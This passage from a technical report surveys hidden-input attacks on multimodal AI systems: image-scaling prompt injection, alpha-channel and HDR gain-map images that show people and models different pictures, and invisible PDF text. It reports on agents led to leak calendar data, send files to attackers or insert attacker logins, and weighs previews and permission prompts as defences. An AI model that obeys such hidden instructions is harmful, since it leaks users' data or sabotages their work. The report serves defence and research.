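| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than two thirds when the final image width rose from 64 to 128 pixels. At 128 pixels, it also varied widely between models, at 30.7 per cent for Claude and 7.0 per cent for Gemini. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their attack works mainly when a system shrinks images very aggressively, and they describe 64 pixels as a stress test. Every source image was 512 pixels wide, so the experiment cannot show whether the scaling ratio or the final size matters more. An attacker who starts with a larger image could match the 64-pixel test's ratio of 8 and still leave the model with an image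 several hundred pixels wide.

The success rates are weak evidence about the services' own resizing, because the researchers shrank the images before submitting them. Under Anthropic's published limits, a 512-pixel image needs no shrinking. An attack also counted as a success only if the model did *not* read the command when the service received the full-size file. To exploit these images, an attacker would need some other step that shrinks them severely, such as an app that sends small thumbnails to the model.

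Zhao and colleagues also do not show whether people can see the command. They compared a model's answers at two sizes and do not claim that the command is invisible to humans. If a person can read it at full size, there is no view mismatch as this report defines it, and the user could notice the attack without a preview.

Their images also differ from the older kind in that the text has to survive when neighbouring pixels are merged, so the method does not seem to depend on a kernel that skips most of the source image. A developer who has switched to a safer scaling method may therefore still be exposed if the application shrinks images far enough.

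### From reading a command to acting on it

In the test described so far, an attack succeeds when a model reads the hidden command, whether or not it obeys. Zhao and colleagues separately tested whether web agents, which are models that operate a browser, would obey such commands. Each agent visited a page with one of the altered images on the right and, on the left, ordinary form fields and buttons along with ten controls belonging to the attacker. For instance, an agent could read "CLICK DELETE" in the image and then click a matching button.

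| Agent's model | Reported the hidden text (baseline) | Reported it (altered images) | Took an action the attacker wanted (baseline) | Took such an action (altered images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

The agents noticed the text about twice as often as in the baseline condition, which the paper does not describe, but they rarely acted on it. With 300 cases per condition, the differences in behaviour were only five extra episodes for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance.

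The agents acted this rarely even though the set-up favoured the attacker by instructing them to look for hidden text in the image and to use the interactive elements on the page. Those instructions also make it hard to interpret the rise in how often agents noticed the text. The page displayed the image at its original 512 pixels, so some agents may have found the text by searching for it, without any help from resizing. Both models have newer successors, which may be more or less likely to follow instructions.

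The low success rate does not contradict the calendar theft, because the conditions were different. Trail of Bits prepared an image for one system and showed that the attack could work, while Zhao and colleagues measured how often general-purpose images succeeded. The calendar theft also shows how much damage a single success can do when the model can use a tool without the user's confirmation. A 4 per cent success rate would be low for an attacker with one target, but it might be enough for one who could send the same image to thousands of people. Trail of Bits recommends a preview but considers other measures stronger, especially requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

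Attackers can also reach the same data without an image. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the problem. An image preview would not have helped, since the instructions were plain text in the invitation. Making preprocessing visible can therefore close one route for prompt injection, but it leaves others open.

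These accounts contain no confirmed case of anyone using image scaling for prompt injection outside research. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* has a headline about hackers already hiding malware in images, but it illustrates the risk with the Trail of Bits demonstration. Gigarefurb's undated article *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* found no evidence of active exploitation when it appeared. It gives the plausible reason that tailoring an image to one system takes a lot of work for a relatively small amount of personal data. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim who checks the uploaded picture afterwards would see the harmless version and might never connect it with the stolen data.

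## Compression, transparency layers, colour and document conversion

An attacker can make the presentation view and the model view differ without a resizing step. An image file can hold transparency values, brightness corrections and orientation tags as well as pixels, and a document can contain text that no page displays. If a person's viewer uses one part of the file and the preprocessing pipeline uses another, the person and the model can receive different content from the same upload. Lossy compression, by contrast, changes the pixels themselves.

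### Lossy compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people rarely notice. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to turn each block into frequency components, as *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. Each block becomes 64 numbers, called coefficients. One gives the block's overall brightness, and each of the others gives the strength of a wave pattern, from broad to very fine. The encoder divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns generally get larger steps, so faint fine detail tends to round to zero.

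The example is a light grey block whose columns alternate between the brightness values 203 and 197. JPEG first subtracts 128 from every value. After the transform, only five coefficients are nonzero. The steps in the table are typical of medium quality.

| Pattern across the block | Coefficient | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 576 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
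| Half a wave | 4.3 | 11 | 0.39 | 0 |
| One and a half waves | 5.1 | 16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Two and a half waves | 7.6 | 40 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Three and a half waves | 21.8 | 61 | 0.36 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the stored values by their steps and produces a uniform block with the value 200, so the stripes are gone. If the columns had alternated between 220 and 180, none of the four wave coefficients would have rounded to zero, and the stripes would have remained in a distorted form.

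Rounding changes a coefficient by at most half a step. With the steps in the table, this can shift a block's average brightness by at most one level out of 255, so compression at this quality cannot turn a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf. Much heavier compression uses larger steps and can destroy small print, but this loss of detail gives an attacker little control over what appears instead.

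An adversarial example is an image with slight alterations that mislead a model but that people do not notice. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, designed adversarial examples that have no effect until the target system preprocesses the image. Compression can also weaken an attack, so *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG as a defence.

In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) shrink a picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, so the effect comes from lower resolution. They call this image compression and describe their method as exploiting it, but their experiments include no JPEG step.

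The pictures came from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For most of the 300 steps, one text prompt controlled the broad shapes and another the fine detail. The finished picture might look like a guitar at full size and a dog when shrunk. Broad shapes survive when a program averages neighbouring pixels, so this attack does not need aliasing.

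An attack counted as successful if a classifier recognised the intended subject at both sizes. The success rate ranged from 43.6 per cent for InceptionV3 to 71.4 per cent for ResNet-50, and was 63.6 per cent for LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. Larger source images raised the success rate, for example to 68.9 per cent for InceptionV3 at 768 × 768 pixels.

The five main classifiers also resize images, to between 224 and 384 pixels. When Yu and colleagues gave them the 512-pixel pictures directly, they still recognised the full-size subject in 65 to 90 per cent of cases. The attack thus depends mainly on an earlier step that shrinks the picture far more than these classifiers do. The "aggressive compression" in the study by Zhao and colleagues was also a downscaling step of this kind.

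### Transparency layers

Some image formats can store an alpha channel, which gives the opacity of each pixel. PNG and WebP have 256 levels of opacity, while a GIF pixel is either fully transparent or fully opaque, according to *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*. JPEG has no alpha channel. When a viewer displays a partly transparent pixel, it blends the stored value with the background of the window:

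displayed value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background

Opacity (α) and brightness both range from 0 to 1, with 0 brightness for black and 1 for white. Since most models work on RGB images, a pipeline often deletes the alpha channel. The model then receives every pixel's stored value at full strength, even if the pixel was almost transparent on the screen.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to receive 0.1, which is nearly black, where a person sees 0.64, a light grey. On a white background, the opacity α must be (1 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64. The attacker can hide a complete second picture by repeating this calculation for every pixel. A white background can only lighten a stored value, so the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. The method also works only in grey pictures or grey areas, because one opacity value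 applies to all three colours of a pixel.

*Transparency Attacks* (2024) used an image file with a hidden layer to show an aeroplane to people and a baby carriage to a model. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) did the same with a stock chart. A human analyst saw a strong upward trend, but the vision version of GPT-4 described the falling line in the hidden layer.

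For *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) read the image-loading code of 80 open-source models and tested 20 cloud services, and found that 98 of the 100 systems deleted the alpha channel. The exceptions were Google's Bard and Google Cloud Vision, which blended the picture with a black or white background, and Xia and Chen made separate attack images for them. The open-source models usually lost the channel in their loading code. OpenCV's image-reading function drops it by default. TensorFlow and Pillow can keep it, but programmers typically removed it.

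Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images and report a 100 per cent success rate wherever a system accepted the file format. ChatGPT read a 20 mph speed limit sign as 75 mph, and Amazon Rekognition identified a picture of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9 per cent confidence. The perfect score is not very surprising, because once the pipeline has deleted the alpha channel, the model receives a clear picture chosen by the attacker and only has to recognise it. The figure of 98 systems out of 100 is more informative, though it describes products from around the start of 2024, and some may have changed since.

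Unlike image-scaling attacks, this one requires no knowledge of the target size or scaling algorithm, but the attacker must anticipate which background the person's viewer uses. Browsers generally use white, but Preview on a Mac uses a grey of about 0.59. Against that grey, the pixel from the example would appear as 0.39, while a neighbouring pixel with the same intended appearance but a hidden value of 0.2 would appear as 0.41, so a faint trace of the hidden picture could show. Xia and Chen reduce this effect by keeping the hidden picture within the darkest fifth of the brightness range. All 20 participants in their experiment identified the visible picture as intended and noticed nothing unusual.

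Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to video in *Can You Trust What You See?*. Most of the players they examined use a black background, which can only darken the stored values, so here the hidden video has to be brighter than the visible one. MP4 files cannot store transparency, but WebM and some other formats can. Yi and colleagues report 100 per cent success against five object detectors, a vision-language model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their main scenario is a self-driving car that processes a manipulated video. That seems less realistic than an attack on a service that accepts uploads, because a car's own camera would not normally record transparency.

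### Colour and brightness layers

Many phones now save photographs for HDR (high dynamic range) screens, which can show brighter highlights than ordinary ones. The file contains a standard picture, called the base, and a gain map, which specifies how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Software that doesn't support gain maps reads only the base. Normally the base and the HDR version show the same scene.

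Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, made files in which the two versions are unrelated pictures. At full strength, an HDR viewer applies this formula to each colour of each pixel:

displayed value = (base + 1/64) × 2^gain − 1/64

The attacker chooses both pictures and solves for the gain. A gain of log₂ 65, or about 6, makes a black base pixel appear white, and a gain of about −6 makes a white one appear black. The offset of 1/64 is necessary because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Each colour channel can have its own gain, so both pictures can be in full colour, and the file can be a JPEG. The attack therefore avoids the two main limits of the alpha-channel method.

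Attackers can get harmful images past moderation by hiding them in the HDR version of a file with a harmless base image. Shen and colleagues hid 100 sexual images this way, choosing ones that six commercial moderation services had all flagged when they received them directly. None of the six services detected any of the hidden images, and neither did nine vision-language models.

The other use is to deceive an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The person sees genuine information in the HDR version, while the agent reads altered facts or instructions in the base. In one example, OpenAI's agent Codex sent a budget file to the attacker's address. Shen and colleagues ran 120 such cases on each of five agents, and between 95 and 100 per cent succeeded. Attacks intended to make the agents publish harmful images succeeded in 31.67 to 100 per cent of cases. The attacks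 worked even on agents using recent models, including Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5.

The person must view the file on an HDR screen that can go brighter than normal white, and the file must still contain its gain map. An app that re-encodes an upload as an ordinary JPEG could remove the map. Shen and colleagues made the screen requirement easier to meet by setting the file to apply the full gain map once the screen can go 1 per cent above normal white. A major social media platform has confirmed the vulnerability and rated it high severity.

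A colour profile specifies how to interpret a file's stored colours, so it can also make two programs display the same file differently. The gain-map attack does not use colour profiles, so its results do not measure what an attacker could do with them.

### Orientation tags and decoders

The measured problems with orientation tags are accidental. *Which Way Is Up?* compares how well 3D vision models work out camera positions from photographs stored sideways and from the same photographs turned upright. On 30 scenes, turning the photographs upright raised Depth Anything 3's score from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but lowered π³'s score from 0.80 to 0.66. Correcting the orientation gives the model the picture a person sees, but does not guarantee a better result.

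Applying the tag is not always correct either. In the original camera files of ETH3D, a collection of test photographs, all 34 sideways pictures are tagged as upright. In another collection, one of 812 photographs is upright but tagged as sideways, so a program that applies the tag turns it on its side. *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) says a common cause is that some editing programs delete the tag, and others leave it unchanged after the user has rotated the picture by hand.

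Such an error can mislead experts. An early draft of *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* wrongly reported that Gemini, a commercial image generator, had inverted light and dark. The researchers' software had ignored an orientation tag and sent Gemini a sideways photograph. Gemini turned it upright, and the researchers compared the result with their own sideways copy. They noticed the mistake only while preparing a figure for the paper.

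Ordinary differences between image decoders rarely affect a model's answer, but a difference is serious when one decoder ignores an entire part of the file, as in the alpha-channel and gain-map attacks.

### Documents

A PDF contains instructions for drawing letters, images and shapes on a page. It also contains machine-readable text, which software can extract without drawing anything. Search, copying and screen readers depend on this text, but nothing guarantees that it matches the visible page. A service can pass a model the extracted text, pictures of the pages, or both.

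In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested the difference with a school algebra quiz. The control version had five problems and an optional challenge. The second version looked the same when printed, which Howard confirmed by comparing the rendered pages, but its text layer contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and several other additions. One addition told an AI solver to state its provider and version, and another asked for a cryptographic signature.

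Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the control version, both assistants solved only what was on the page. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem correctly, giving 3 and 8. Neither complied with the signing request or visibly stated its model identity. Claude explained that it had included the sixth problem for completeness, since the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes for AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem.

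Howard tested each version once per assistant, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate, and did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. The test still shows that a model can reject suspicious commands and accept an ordinary-looking task that the user never saw. The user could discover the hidden problem afterwards only because both assistants mentioned it in their answer sheets.

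Other evidence suggests hidden text can influence models much more strongly. Search Engine Journal describes a 2026 study by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, who hid instructions in 100 real research papers and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to review them. Instructions to write a positive review worked more than 98 per cent of the time on both systems. A direct instruction about the review may be more effective than Howard's odd requests, and the studies may have used different model versions.

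People already use this method outside research. Mohan Zhang and colleagues found hidden prompt injections in about 1 per cent of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90 per cent of these injections were blocks of keywords that could make a candidate look more suitable, with no explicit command. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing instructions to AI models in three-point white type. The court noticed the unusual amount of white space and sanctioned him.

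### Which cases a preview would expose

A picture of the model view would expose many of the image attacks, but not those whose harmful content appears only in the presentation view. Text that does not appear on the page requires a different kind of preview.

| Case | Would a picture of the model view expose it? | What else must be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme shrinking | Yes | Nothing |
| Deleted alpha channel, hidden content for the model | Yes | Nothing |
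| Gain map, altered facts in the base | Yes | Nothing |
| Gain map, harmful HDR version | No, because the base is harmless | The gain map or the HDR version |
| Ignored or wrong orientation tag | Usually | The tag, if the correct orientation is unclear |
| Text missing from the page | No | The extracted text |

Displaying the original file, as Vertex AI Studio does, would not help here either, because the browser would again blend the transparency or apply the gain map. A small preview may also be too dark to show an alpha-channel attack clearly, since the hidden picture can lie entirely in the darkest fifth of the brightness range.

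In moderation, the attacker is the person who uploads the file, so showing that person the model view achieves nothing. The service would instead have to find out what other people will see, which means detecting the gain map and checking the HDR version as well.

No preview would reveal an adversarial example like those of Zou and colleagues, because the altered picture looks normal to a person even though the model produces the wrong output. This is not a view mismatch as defined here.

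Images of the pages would have been identical for both versions of Howard's quiz, and white type is invisible on white paper. The extracted text would reveal both the difference between the quizzes and the white type, but only if someone reads it. That is easy with a five-question quiz, but in a long contract, a reader would have to compare the extracted text with the pages line by line to notice one added sentence.

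## Showing the user what the model receives

In the calendar theft, the user saw a harmless full-size picture, and the command was legible only in the smaller version that Gemini received. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that any system that transforms an input always show the end user what the model receives, "even in CLI and API tools". The abstract of the firm's Black Hat talk also lists displaying the processed image as what the firm calls a practical defence.

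A preview doesn't depend on recognising a known attack. The hidden content of an image-scaling attack has to be clear in the image the model receives, so an attacker who blurs it to hide it from the user risks hiding it from the model too.

A working preview needs four steps:

1. The system captures the model view after the last transformation.
2. It displays that image at a readable size, without resampling it into something else.
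3. It asks the user to approve the image, or at least informs the user.
4. The model acts.

### Capturing the right picture

Having the app shrink its own copy of the upload for display is risky, because that copy may not match what the model receives. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* gives an example in which a 3744 × 6660 picture of a sloth becomes a shark when TensorFlow's default method reduces it to 299 × 299 pixels. If the output is one pixel larger or smaller, only the corners contain traces of the shark. The paper then adds a boat that appears at 224 × 224, so a single file holds three different pictures. If an app displayed the image at 224 pixels while the model received it at 299, the attacker could choose one picture to reassure the user and another to reach the model.

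The preview has to come from the same run of the preprocessing code as the model's input. An app developer can't produce such a preview when the provider resizes images on its own servers. Resizing a copy to the published dimensions is not enough, because the provider may use a different resampling kernel. The provider would have to save the resized image and send it back.

Normalisation complicates the capture. The system can either reverse the normalisation or save a copy of the picture just before it. Saving a copy is simpler, but it is safe only if no later step changes the picture. The server must also keep the array that the user approved. If it processes the file again after approval, perhaps with updated software or for a different model, the user has approved a different input from the one the model receives.

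Sending the image back takes some bandwidth. The 2212 × 1659 version of the phone photograph occupies about 11 megabytes before compression. Lossless compression would reduce that without changing any pixels. Heavy JPEG compression would reduce it further, but could erase small print that the model can still read.

### Fitting it on the screen

A small model view is hard to inspect. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, a 299-pixel image is less than 2 centimetres wide if each image pixel takes up one screen pixel. The app can enlarge it by repeating every pixel as a block of, say, 3 × 3, which looks coarse but shows exactly what the model received.

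A large model view, such as a 2212-pixel image, doesn't fit across most phone screens, so the app will probably shrink it, which adds another resizing step with its own kernel. Small text may disappear again, and an attacker who knows the app could design the image for that step. The user therefore needs to be able to zoom in until each image pixel fills at least one screen pixel.

Tiling gives the app more images to show, and few people would check 12 tiles and a thumbnail one by one. The app could instead join the tiles into one image, with lines marking the cuts, and display the thumbnail beside it. The app must include the thumbnail because a separate resize produces it, and an attacker might target only that resize.

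Command-line programs often run in text-only windows, but they could save the preview as a file and open it in an image viewer. An API could offer a separate request that processes an image and returns the result without running the model, so that apps built on the API could show the preview first. Returning the processed image along with the answer would be easier, but by then the model might already have used a tool.

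### Whether to ask, and when

Informing the user without waiting for a reply takes little time, but a model connected to email can send data before the user has looked at the picture. Asking the user to confirm every upload would be safer, but it would delay many harmless requests, such as a question about a plant's name.

A compromise would be to let the model answer immediately and show the preview only before a sensitive action, next to the request to confirm the tool call. In the calendar theft, the user would then have seen the command in the picture and the request to send an email side by side. This would not help against an attacker who only wants a false answer, since the model would never call a tool. The preview would then have to appear with the answer.

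A preview attached to an upload button does not appear when the model fetches an image itself. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports an attack of this kind, which the security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository, and the model fetches it when a developer asks the model to build something based on that repository. In DeepKeep's example, the developer wanted a basic information page for a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep is a vendor and the article gives no success rates, so this is a claim that the attack can work, with little indication of how often it would.

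An agent may also work while the user is doing something else. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 per cent of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight. A batch job that processes thousands of scanned invoices has the same problem, since it is meant to save people from looking at each one. In these settings a preview can only serve as a record to check later, unless an automatic check stops the job and alerts someone.

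### How people respond to security warnings

Even when someone is there, they have to look at the preview, understand it and decline. Browser warnings provide good field data on whether people look and decline. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million warnings during normal browsing. The users had agreed to share data with the browser makers, or used early versions that shared some by default. The table gives the share of warnings that users bypassed.

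| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of the six warnings, which contradicts the common view that people ignore every security message. However, the malware and phishing warnings filled the whole page, named a danger, discouraged the user from continuing and were almost always right. A preview does not warn of a danger, and the picture it shows would nearly always be harmless. In that respect it is closer to the identity warnings, which users had some reason to dismiss because a badly configured server often causes them.

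A display that doesn't interrupt the user is easier to miss. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study by Egelman and colleagues, who sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack fooled 90 per cent of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45 per cent of those who saw its interrupting warning and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. A small thumbnail in the corner of a chat window would probably have the same weakness as the passive warning.

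People also decide quickly. Of the Chrome users who bypassed an identity warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds. That is enough time to notice that an image shows a wolf instead of a sheep, but not enough to read a paragraph of small text in one of several tiles. Extra clicks don't seem to deter people much. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see the warning and then click as often as necessary.

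### Habituation and permission prompts

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless previews may stop looking at them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The browser data is consistent with it, since Chrome users bypassed the most common identity error more often and more quickly than the rarer ones.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in people who review code written by AI agents. They compared each reviewer's early and late reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The rise remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so improvement in the agents' code is a less likely explanation. They consider habituation under a growing workload the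 best explanation, although some of the change could still be justified trust.

Permission prompts in AI agents are closer to what a preview would require of users. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may just want the work done differently, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people engage more with a display that concerns the result they care about.

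Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

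These figures may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Each tester met one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its automated check. But even if the true rate were three times as high, most dangerous commands would have got through.

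People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions.

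The overall figure includes an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many users might welcome such a call, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved it. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68 per cent. Reading private messages was more clearly an intrusion, but 12 of the 34 allowed it.

Yan's participants may have blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third of the actions went too far. An image preview that showed a large, clear command would be as easy to understand as those prompts. But real attacks would be rare, as in Anthropic's study, so the preview's benefit might depend heavily on how many harmless previews the user had already seen.

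Yan also tested a design in which people set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting files. For 114 of 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask first. They approved 66.8 per cent of the actions it asked about that went too far, a higher share than in the group that had to approve everything. Yet they reported as much control as the others. A preview could create the same false sense of security in someone who likes having it but rarely looks closely.

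Permission prompts are also becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If a preview appears only with a permission prompt, users of these products will seldom see it.

### An experiment on previews

There seems to be no published controlled experiment on whether previews of a model's input help people stop attacks. The closest study, *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024), asked people to find out why an image classifier was performing badly. Most of the 78 qualifying respondents had some training in computer science. The respondents saw some of the classifier's training pictures of cats and dogs at full size, all altered by an image-scaling attack with exaggerated traces.

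Most respondents suspected the training images, but only two said that someone had tampered with them. Five others mentioned the visible noise. Some wrote that the dogs had too many cat features, which is nearly right, but they blamed the choice of pictures. People may notice something odd without suspecting an attack, which is a good reason to include a short explanation with a preview.

Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack and gave the respondents a quiz with three altered and four ordinary images. On average, respondents marked 57 per cent of the altered images and 37 per cent of the ordinary ones. At those rates, only a little over half of the images they marked were altered.

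These respondents had to look for traces in the full-size image. A preview would have shown them a cat where the original shows a dog, which should be much easier to notice. It is still unknown how many people would notice the difference during ordinary work, since the 36-person study did not test previews either.

An experiment could settle this by giving participants an ordinary task with about 50 images, such as sorting receipts with an assistant, and making one of the images an attack. It would need four groups:

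- One group sees no preview.
- One sees the model view beside the answer.
- One has to approve the model view before the assistant acts.
- One has to approve the original image.

Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of seeing the model view from the effect of being interrupted. The researchers should place the attack at a random point in the session to measure habituation, and pay a bonus that participants lose if the attack succeeds. They should also record how often participants reject harmless images and how long they take. If 14 per cent of one group and 28 per cent of another stopped the attack, the study would need about 130 participants per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

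The type of attack should vary too. A sheep that becomes a wolf is easy to spot in the preview, but a line of small text in one of twelve tiles may be no easier to spot than a dangerous command in a list of ordinary ones.

### Text that is faint in both views

Some attacks don't depend on a mismatch between the original input and the version the model receives, so comparing the two won't reveal them. For example, an attacker can write instructions in letters so faint that people overlook them in both versions, and rely on the model to read them.

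*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) tested such text on 500 photographs of cats and dogs with the open model Llava-Next-72B. The method places the text where the photograph's colour is most even, shifting the pixels under each letter by a fixed amount. The text was an instruction to name a particular wrong breed and not to describe the image. Without the attack, the model chose the correct breed from four options in 91.0 per cent of cases.

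| Maximum change per colour value, out of 255 | Model named the attacker's breed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% |
| 16 | 65.4% |
| 32 | 76.6% |

Each figure is the best result from 15 combinations of font size and number of repetitions, so an attacker who could not try them all might do worse. The attack also needs a capable model. In a preliminary test with much more visible text, smaller models could read the instructions but did not follow them.

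Zhu describes the attack as covert enough to evade human detection, but did not test this on people. On a light grey wall with a pixel value of 200, letters at 208 would be hard to see, but most people would probably notice letters at 232. The higher success rates may therefore come from text that users could spot in the original picture without a preview.

InkJect partly relies on the same weakness. According to Davison, DeepKeep used near-invisible formatting such as white text on a white background. In an image, letters of exactly the same white as the background would not change the pixels, so the text must differ slightly in color for the model to read it. A faithful preview would reproduce that difference, but the user would still see a blank area.

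Developers could add a second copy of the model view with much stronger contrast. This would bring out faint letters on a plain background and the very dark pictures that some alpha-channel attacks use, but it would also amplify the texture in textured photographs. Developers could also run text recognition on the model view and display the results. DeepKeep claims that skewed or distorted text defeated such scanners while the models could still read it. If so, the display could show no text even though the model had received a command.

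### Clutter, delay and confusion

For most uploads, a preview would take up space without giving the user any useful information, and having to approve it would take time. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, checking 10,000 images would take about 22 hours. Some previews would cause needless worry, because cropping, blurring and the empty rows that Anthropic adds at the bottom can look like faults to someone who doesn't know about preprocessing.

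One reply is to interrupt the user only when the original and resized images differ in meaning. Comparing pixels is not enough, since resizing changes almost every image. A detector by Zhao and colleagues, which looks for text that appears only at smaller sizes, flagged 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 harmless ones. Users relying on it would have seen no preview for the other 42 attack images, 17 of which still worked on the test model. The evaluation also used models rather than people to judge whether the text was hidden at full size. With only 70 harmless images tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent, or two needless interruptions a day for someone who uploads 50 images. That is still far fewer than 50, and users should be less likely to habituate to a preview they see only occasionally.

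Developers could also put the preview behind a link. This would avoid clutter, but very few people would open it. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 per cent of Chrome's identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. The victim of an attack also has no reason to suspect the picture, so an optional preview would protect few ordinary users. It would mainly help developers who are trying to explain a strange answer.

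For unattended agents and batch jobs, the system can log the model view together with the actions that followed. An investigator can then find out what happened, although the log does not stop the first attack. In the calendar theft, the log would have contained the hidden command. However, logging the model view means that the service keeps a second copy of images that may be private. The service could save space by storing only the original and recreating the model view when needed, but it would also have to record the exact software versions and settings, because a different decoder or scaling method might not reproduce the hidden text.

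## Telling developers what the pipeline does

Pipeline documentation can supply the software versions and settings needed to recreate a model view from a log. Developers can also use these before release to test what the model will receive.

### What a developer needs to know

A developer can reproduce the input the model receives only by running the same preprocessing steps in the same order with the same settings. Some of these details matter much more for security than others.

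| Detail | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|
| Target size | An attack image may work at one output size only, so a test at a slightly different size can miss it |
| Scaling algorithm and antialiasing | They determine how many source pixels an attacker has to change |
| Library and version | The same method name can mean different arithmetic, and defaults change between releases |
| Colour handling, including transparency | Deleting an alpha channel can reveal a second picture |
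| Order of the steps | The same steps in another order can give a different picture |
| Orientation | A sideways picture can change the answer, but rarely hides anything |
| Compression quality | Heavy compression can erase small print, but gives an attacker little control |

Pillow's resize function shows why the order of preprocessing steps matters. It normally uses bicubic scaling with antialiasing, but it always uses nearest-neighbour for images that store their colours in a numbered palette, as GIFs do. A program that converts a GIF to RGB before resizing gets the protection of a wide kernel. If it resizes first, it copies one source pixel for each output pixel, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

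Libraries also place their sampling positions differently, so a test with the wrong library may show nothing unusual. The simplest way to document these details is to name the exact function, its settings and the library version.

### What the providers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all explain how their APIs size images. The table compares their main guides on resizing as of the dates shown.

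| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 November 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Size after resizing | Exact rule with Python code | Limits and formulas for each model and detail level | Maximum tokens per image, no pixel sizes |
| Padding and tiling | Pads the bottom and right edges to a multiple of 28 pixels | 32-pixel patches, or 512-pixel tiles for some older models | Not stated |
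| Way to avoid resizing | Optional error for oversized images | "Original" detail, within each model's limits | Not stated |
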